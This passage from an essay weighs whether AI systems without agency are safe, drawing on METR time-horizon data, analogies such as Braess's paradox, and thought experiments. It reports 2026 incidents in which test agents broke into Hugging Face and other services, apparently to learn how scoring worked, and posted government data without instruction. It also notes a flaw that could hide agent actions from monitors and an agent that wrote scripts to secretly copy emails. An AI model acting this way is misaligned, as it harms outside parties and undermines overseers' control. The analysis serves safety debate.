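Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, meaning the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 will succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, so the agent itself may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

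METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is about a sixtyfold increase. A correction two months after publication lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, a small change compared with that increase.

METR's chart is strong evidence that agents can now do much longer tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from agency. METR runs all the models it compares as agents, so the chart mostly shows what happens when developers put better models into a loop. *Aren't AIs just tools*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of advanced AI, treats the chart as a sign of growing initiative, because a longer task requires an AI to do more on its own. That is partly right, since an agent must notice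 its own mistakes during a long task because nobody else will. But the port of Bun was a very long task, and people had settled almost everything about its goal in advance, so a long task requires less independence than it may seem to.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 figures, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. It linked the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when this training would already make up a large share of computing spending.

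### How far to trust the time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours but says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) helps explain why, since most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If an agent passes nearly all the tasks in a test, the results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

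Even below that limit, equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive and the more recent growth more impressive.

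The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the average as exact. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of four hours might really be under two hours or over nine. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

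Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, describes two readings of the chart in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*. Some people extend the line and conclude that AI will soon do tasks that take a month. Others point out that a system that fails half the time isn't much use, and that METR has to cut its tasks off from the context in which people normally work. Toner sees some truth in both.

In November 2026, METR tried to address the complaint about context by updating its measurements with new tests that include longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Progress on some abilities is still exponential, but the models are weaker on tasks that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report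 by MIT Technology Review. In one test, the models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A loop helps when the results of an action show whether it was a good one, which fits the contrast between Bun and the two research papers. A failed test can reveal a programmer's mistake within seconds, but a bad research direction may look fine for months. It is also harder to train models for tasks like research, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure.

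### Agents at work inside AI companies

The companies that make agents are among their heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI was already using agents in March, so the improvement came from better models, better scaffolds and perhaps researchers who had learned which tasks to delegate, rather than from adding agency to a tool.

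OpenAI had reported in September that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Unlike the November figure, this one leaves out failed tasks. For example, if 80 of 100 tasks succeeded and people intervened in 45 of those 80, more than half of the successes would have needed help, and agents would have completed 35 percent of all the tasks alone.

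An agent that usually fails can still save time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours and that it has a 46 percent chance of completing. She spends 20 minutes checking the result and does the whole task herself if it is wrong. On average she spends 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, instead of 180. If checking took more than about 83 minutes, it would be faster on average to do the task herself from the start.

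The average success rate of "nearly half" on such research tasks also combines high rates for some kinds of work with low rates for others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upwards to allow for failures caused by ambiguous requests and broken software. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and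 the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

Some of this gap arises because the measures use different people's times. METR times skilled people who may be new to the problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Researchers may also give agents messier work than METR does, and an 80 percent standard is demanding. OpenAI's agents manage nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so they could still be quite useful on tasks much longer than Naam's 16 minutes. He is right, though, that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone for two days' work.

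Anthropic's experience suggests that agents can be very valuable while people still direct them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and much of that to people using it as a research assistant. It saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People often misjudge their own productivity, and if staff really produced 12 times as much, the company's models might be expected to improve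 more than 1.9 times as fast.

We can check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training wasn't the cause.

### What people choose

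Gwern's prediction is about preferences, so it matters what people use when they have both options. Cursor, a program for writing code, has both a suggestion feature, called Tab, and an agent. Tab proposes the next few lines, and the programmer presses a key to accept them. The agent takes a task and edits the files itself. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote in February 2026 that the program had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, but now had twice as many agent users as Tab users.

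The ratio changed fivefold in less than a year, among people who could just as easily have kept using the tool. This is good evidence for Gwern's view in programming. Both features were available throughout, so the change probably happened because better models made the agent worth using, which fits his claim that people will prefer agents once they aren't considerably worse. However, many of these programmers still use both features, and the numbers don't measure how much each contributes to their work.

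OpenAI's researchers also seem to value agents highly. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62 percent more than in September, despite the security incidents of that summer. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff, though people may offer more in a survey than they would in practice. The researchers were also choosing between keeping the agents and losing them, so we don't know how much they would have given up to keep an equally capable model that could only make suggestions.

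Developers have financial reasons for the shift, in addition to demand from users. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes developers promoting agents under pressure to show a return on investments of many billions of dollars. At the time, Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, recommended agents only for very clearly defined "menial and repetitive tasks" and said he would hesitate to trust them with something like legal sentencing. Toner also expects strong commercial incentives to lead to very autonomous and general systems, unless they prove infeasible or people decide against them.

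Large companies are adopting agents more slowly than programmers have. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in August 2026 that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent. These companies may be like the factory owners who bought electric motors but kept the old shafts, with the benefits still to come, or they may be buying agents because their competitors are. McKinsey's figures can't distinguish these explanations, and they don't show whether the same companies would have earned less with a good chat model. A company could test this by giving some teams an agent and others the same model without permission to act, then comparing their work a year later.

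## Whether a system without agency is safe

A company that gave some teams an agent and others the same model without permission to act could also count the accidents. Many people would expect the second group to have hardly any, because they take the comparisons with older technologies as a reassurance about danger as well as a promise of usefulness. The reassurance runs:

1. The worst dangers that people fear from advanced AI come from systems that pursue aims of their own.
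2. A tool has no aims of its own.
3. So an AI that remains a tool isn't very dangerous.

A lack of agency doesn't by itself make a system safe. Even if the worst danger comes from agency, a system without it can still be very dangerous in some other way, as fire is.

### City fires

The Great Fire of London had no goals, but it destroyed about 13,200 houses and 87 churches in four days. It started in a bakery in Pudding Lane early on 2 September 1666, after a dry summer. Most houses had timber frames and stood close together, and a strong east wind carried the flames from roof to roof. The usual remedy was to pull down houses in the fire's path, but the mayor hesitated, reportedly because he worried about who would pay to rebuild them.

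Much of this carries over to software. In January 2003 a program called Slammer began sending copies of itself to random internet addresses. The number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached at least 75,000, which was most of those the program could infect. Slammer contained no instruction to damage anything, but the traffic it created put cash machines out of service and delayed flights. Like fire, it had no aims, but it spread by its own effects and did harm. Containment mattered too, since computers with a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier were safe.

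A fire doesn't predict what firefighters will do and work around it. Suppose a building has 100 fire doors, each with a 1 percent chance of standing open. A fire that reaches one door has a 1 percent chance of getting through. A burglar who can try all 100 has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one open, and he can try again later. An AI agent can also search for a way through, so barriers that are good enough for fire may not be good enough for the agent.

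### Harm by accident and harm by pursuit of a goal

In *AGI isn't just a technology*, Herd puts this difference at the centre of the debate about AI risk. He writes that technologies do what people design them to do, apart from accidents and side effects such as boiler explosions and the spread of misinformation online. He accepts that such effects could threaten humanity's future, but he thinks it would be more dangerous to create something that becomes smarter than people and tries to kill them. He wants to discuss that risk first and separately.

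The distinction is useful because the two kinds of harm call for different precautions. A boiler's safety valve has to withstand pressures that an engineer can calculate, while a prison wall has to withstand people who study it. But Herd groups misuse with accidents, even though misuse usually involves a person pursuing a goal. A fire has no aims, but an arsonist can plan when to set it, for example by waiting until the fire engines are on the other side of town. A tool AI could help him more than matches do, because it could do some of the planning. So a tool's lack of goals protects people from goals that might arise in the tool, but not from the goals of whoever is using it.

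Tools can also do harm when nobody intends any.

### A shortcut that makes 4,000 drivers late

Good advice can be harmful when enough people take it.

1. A tool gives many people advice, and they follow it.
2. Each piece of advice is the best available for the person who gets it.
3. Each person who follows the advice makes things slightly worse for others.
4. So they can all end up worse off than if they had never had the option the tool recommends.

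The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the standard example in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The route through B has the same two types of road in the opposite order. The drivers divide evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45, or 65 minutes.

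The city then opens a free road from A to B, so short that driving it takes no time. The first driver to use it can take both narrow roads and arrive in about 40 minutes, so others copy her. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, the narrow road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on the wide road. The same is true of the narrow road from B to End. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads, and the trip takes 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 85, so nobody does. The new road adds 15 minutes to each driver's trip, or 1,000 hours in total each morning.

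A route planner can speed up this process by showing everyone the shortcut. If x drivers switch to the shortcut, half from each old route, their trip takes 40 + x/100 minutes and everyone else's takes 65 + x/200 minutes.

| Drivers using the shortcut | Their time (minutes) | Everyone else's time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
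| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The shortcut reduces the average trip time only while fewer than 1,000 people use it. But it always saves the person taking it at least five minutes, so the route planner is right to tell each user that the shortcut is faster. The planner could show it to just 500 people, but the other 3,500 would then have trips more than 20 minutes longer and a good reason to switch to a rival app.

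An independent check on the total would help, because a city that measured journey times could see the average rise and close the road. Making the advice easier to understand wouldn't help, since every driver already understands it. The harm in this case is also small and easy to reverse. A similar process did much more harm in October 1987, when many American funds followed a formula for selling shares as prices fell. Each fund was trying to protect itself, but the selling pushed prices down further and led to more selling. Share prices fell by more than 20 percent in a day, though the formula wasn't the only cause. Stock exchanges later introduced automatic pauses in trading, which limit the total damage without requiring any investor to act against her own interest.

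### Why the highest-scoring plan can be a bad one

A tool can also harm a single user by recommending a bad plan.

1. A planning tool scores possible plans and reports the one with the highest score.
2. The score leaves out, or gets wrong, some of what people care about.
3. The more plans the tool considers, the more likely it is that the winner scores well because of such a mistake.
4. So a tool can recommend a harmful plan without having any harmful aim.

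The third premise matters because a more powerful search can make the tool's advice worse unless the scoring also improves. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that makes it score higher than every sound plan. If the tool considers 100 plans, there is about a 1 percent chance that it finds a flawed one. If it considers a million, it will find about 100 and almost certainly recommend one of them. Picking a plan at random from the same million would carry a risk of only one in 10,000.

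Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, he despairs and takes his own life, and the disease is gone at no cost. Changing how the tool scores its answers may just produce a different failure. If it scores only how good the final outcome is, it may tell the patient something false because believing it would lead him to that outcome. If it scores his happiness, it may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky argues that "just make suggestions" is much harder to turn into a program than it sounds, though he doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain.

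The example depends on what the tool scores. It could predict the result of carrying out each treatment and report the best one, or it could predict the result of displaying each possible answer and display the one with the best result. Only the second kind of tool would tell the patient he is doomed in order to change what he does. Karnofsky's sketch describes the first kind, and commenters on *Tools versus agents* defended tools with a similar distinction. This is a good defence if developers can keep the reader's reaction out of the score. They don't do so with today's chat models, which they train partly on whether people like the answers.

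Even a tool of the first kind can report a plan with terrible results. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines asking one to prevent human suffering. The tool's list of plans might begin with many ways of killing everyone, continue with ways of lobotomising everyone, and never get to curing diseases. People would reject these plans immediately, which is an advantage over an agent that carries out the first one. But Armstrong points out that a plan people would abandon halfway scores badly, since it wouldn't achieve the goal. The top plans would therefore be ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Good plans have this property too, so it isn't a sign that something is wrong, but it does mean that people can't rely on noticing a bad plan once it is under way.

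Narrower questions make a tool safer because it has fewer plans to consider and needs to know less. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a system that receives some axioms and a mathematical statement, looks for a proof, and returns to its original state. It would know too little about people to manipulate them. Another replied that it would be useful only for mathematics. With some physics it could solve engineering problems, and with detailed knowledge of people it could do far more, but it might also become very dangerous. Limiting what a system knows therefore makes it less useful, though the loss may often be small. For example, a program that designs bridges doesn't need to know how to persuade people.

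Multiple checks help too, provided they are independent. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans a year, of which ten are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those, missing one a year. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, both will miss the same harmful plan only once every ten years on average. But if all reviewers rely on the tool's own summaries, and the summaries conceal the problem in one harmful plan out of 20, at least one will get through every two years on average, however many reviewers there are. It would be better for one reviewer to test the plan in separate software without reading the summary.

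### Paperclips by tomorrow

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argues that the danger comes from being extremely good at finding solutions, and that agency is only a means of carrying out a dangerous one. Some agents, such as dogs, aren't very dangerous, and a nuclear weapon is dangerous without being an agent because it is close to the best possible solution for making a large explosion.

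The essay tells a story about a language model that has no wants and no memory, and can't think further ahead than a person could in about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would ask the model for more ideas and then carry them out. The user doesn't run it. If he had, Veedrac suggests, copies of the model might have gone on improving the program until together they formed a powerful agent whose only aim was paperclips. The model had no wish for this to happen and wrote the program only because it was a good answer to the question.

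The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this separates agency from problem-solving too sharply, because people have to think while carrying out a plan as well as beforehand. Veedrac replied that working out a good next step is still different from taking it. Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that an extremely accurate answer can be harmless, such as the exact length of a piece of wood. Veedrac said that answer is harmless because the question leaves so little room for different answers, which is also a reason to think that narrow questions make tools safer.

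The story's disaster happens only if someone runs the program, so the story is about a tool that becomes an agent. Human oversight would prevent it, as long as nobody was careless. Veedrac also imagines asking only for advice about a paperclip factory and getting a design for machines that copy themselves, machines that somebody could later use to kill everyone. This is a better test because it involves no AI agent. Something similar has happened with human researchers. The chemists who split uranium in 1938 were studying what happens when neutrons hit it, and less than seven years later other people had used the answer to build bombs.

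### Advice to promote the adviser

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argues that a tool might recommend giving itself more power.

1. The best plan for a goal makes the most effective use of the resources that the user controls.
2. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more effective than any of the others.
3. So for almost any goal, the best plan is probably to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

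This needn't be explicit in the plan. It might be a side effect of some complicated project, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends. Consultants sometimes advise a client to hire more consultants, and the client can suspect them of self-interest. A tool has no self-interest, but it may give the same kind of advice because the plan scores well.

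Sometimes the recommendation would be right. An airline with 3,000 passengers to rebook, for example, probably should let a program make the bookings. The danger is that people will give the program more power than the job needs, or find it hard to take it back.

Commenters replied that limited requests avoid the problem. One wrote that someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that would turn it into an agent. Another commenter compared the problem to designing bridges, which engineers build to survive all but the very rarest earthquakes. That is a reasonable standard, but bridge engineers have records of how often large earthquakes occur, and nobody has such records for advanced AI. Armstrong said the real question was how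 far his simple example applies to actual systems.

Google Maps can't recommend putting itself in charge of the car, because it searches only for routes. Developers can't as easily prevent an AI that gives general business advice from recommending more software, because that is often good advice. But the danger that a plan gives software too much control is one of the easier ones to check for. A manager who overlooks a subtle mistake in a plan's economics can probably still see that one step gives a program access to the company's bank account.

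### The break-in at Hugging Face

These three arguments were largely thought experiments when people first applied them to AI, but there is now more direct evidence about agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

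OpenAI's technical report called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Inc. Russia reports that the test was almost impossible, and that OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's persistence and the way the agents interacted. The agents kept looking for ways to complete the test anyway, and eventually got into another company's computers.

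The break-in doesn't fit clearly on either side of Herd's distinction. Unlike an exploding boiler, the agents were pursuing a goal, but people had given them that goal, and there is no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. In Harari's terms, they were closer to a knife that decides for itself than to mercenaries.

Requiring a person to approve each action would probably have prevented the attack. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites about 17,600 attack actions over two and a half days, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 293 hours, or five people working at any given time. Few reviewers would knowingly have approved an attack on another company, but they would also have had to read all the harmless actions and might have become as inattentive as the programmers who approve code without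 comment.

Agency alone wasn't enough to cause the break-in, since a weaker model could have been just as persistent and still failed to get in. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agency is dangerous in a system that is very good at hacking, but much weaker evidence about agency in a system that books flights.

### Four pauses

The companies responded by stopping some of their work. The table lists the main pauses from July to December.

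| Company and time | What it paused | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, and some training | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Some reinforcement learning | Agents in tests had acted on the internet without permission |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with software tools | A research model had gained limited internet access |
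| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | More time for security and alignment |

According to OpenAI's account, its first pause began immediately with runs that could execute code. Nolan (2026) describes the second pause in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both times, OpenAI decided what to pause partly by whether a system could act, which suggests that it saw the ability to act as a large part of the danger.

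Just before OpenAI announced the September pause, it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites that summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. The problem came entirely from the posting. A search tool could have found the same information, but it would only have shown it to the user.

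OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had barred internet access, used teams of agents to look for ways out, and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. A company that runs capable agents depends heavily on its barriers, as a city of timber houses does, and it may not know where the gaps are.

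More incidents came to light in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but discovered them only months after they happened. On 16 November California sued the company, citing at least 80 cases in which its agents had exceeded their limits. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

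Two days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them, so they did no harm. A chat model could write the same scripts, which would also be harmless until somebody ran them without reading them.

### The harm that nobody counts

We can't tell from the 80 cases how much safer a system that only answers questions would be, because nobody has published the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble, or a comparable count of harmful answers from chat models. Harmful answers are also harder to count. A company that suffers a break-in has records of it and a reason to investigate, but 10,000 people who follow slightly bad medical advice may never find out that it came from the same system.

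In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's answers had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The alleged harm came only from what the system wrote to him, so removing its access to other software would not have prevented it.

The latest proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic would restrict what AI may do and also slow or limit the growth of its capabilities. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the first stage of training the company's next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects would continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help develop better models.

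The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of people. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains their reasoning that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become difficult to control once people can't understand its decisions. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about plans that nobody can check. September's halt to the use of software tools would have had little effect on a system that only answers questions, but a limit on intelligence would apply to it as much as to an agent.
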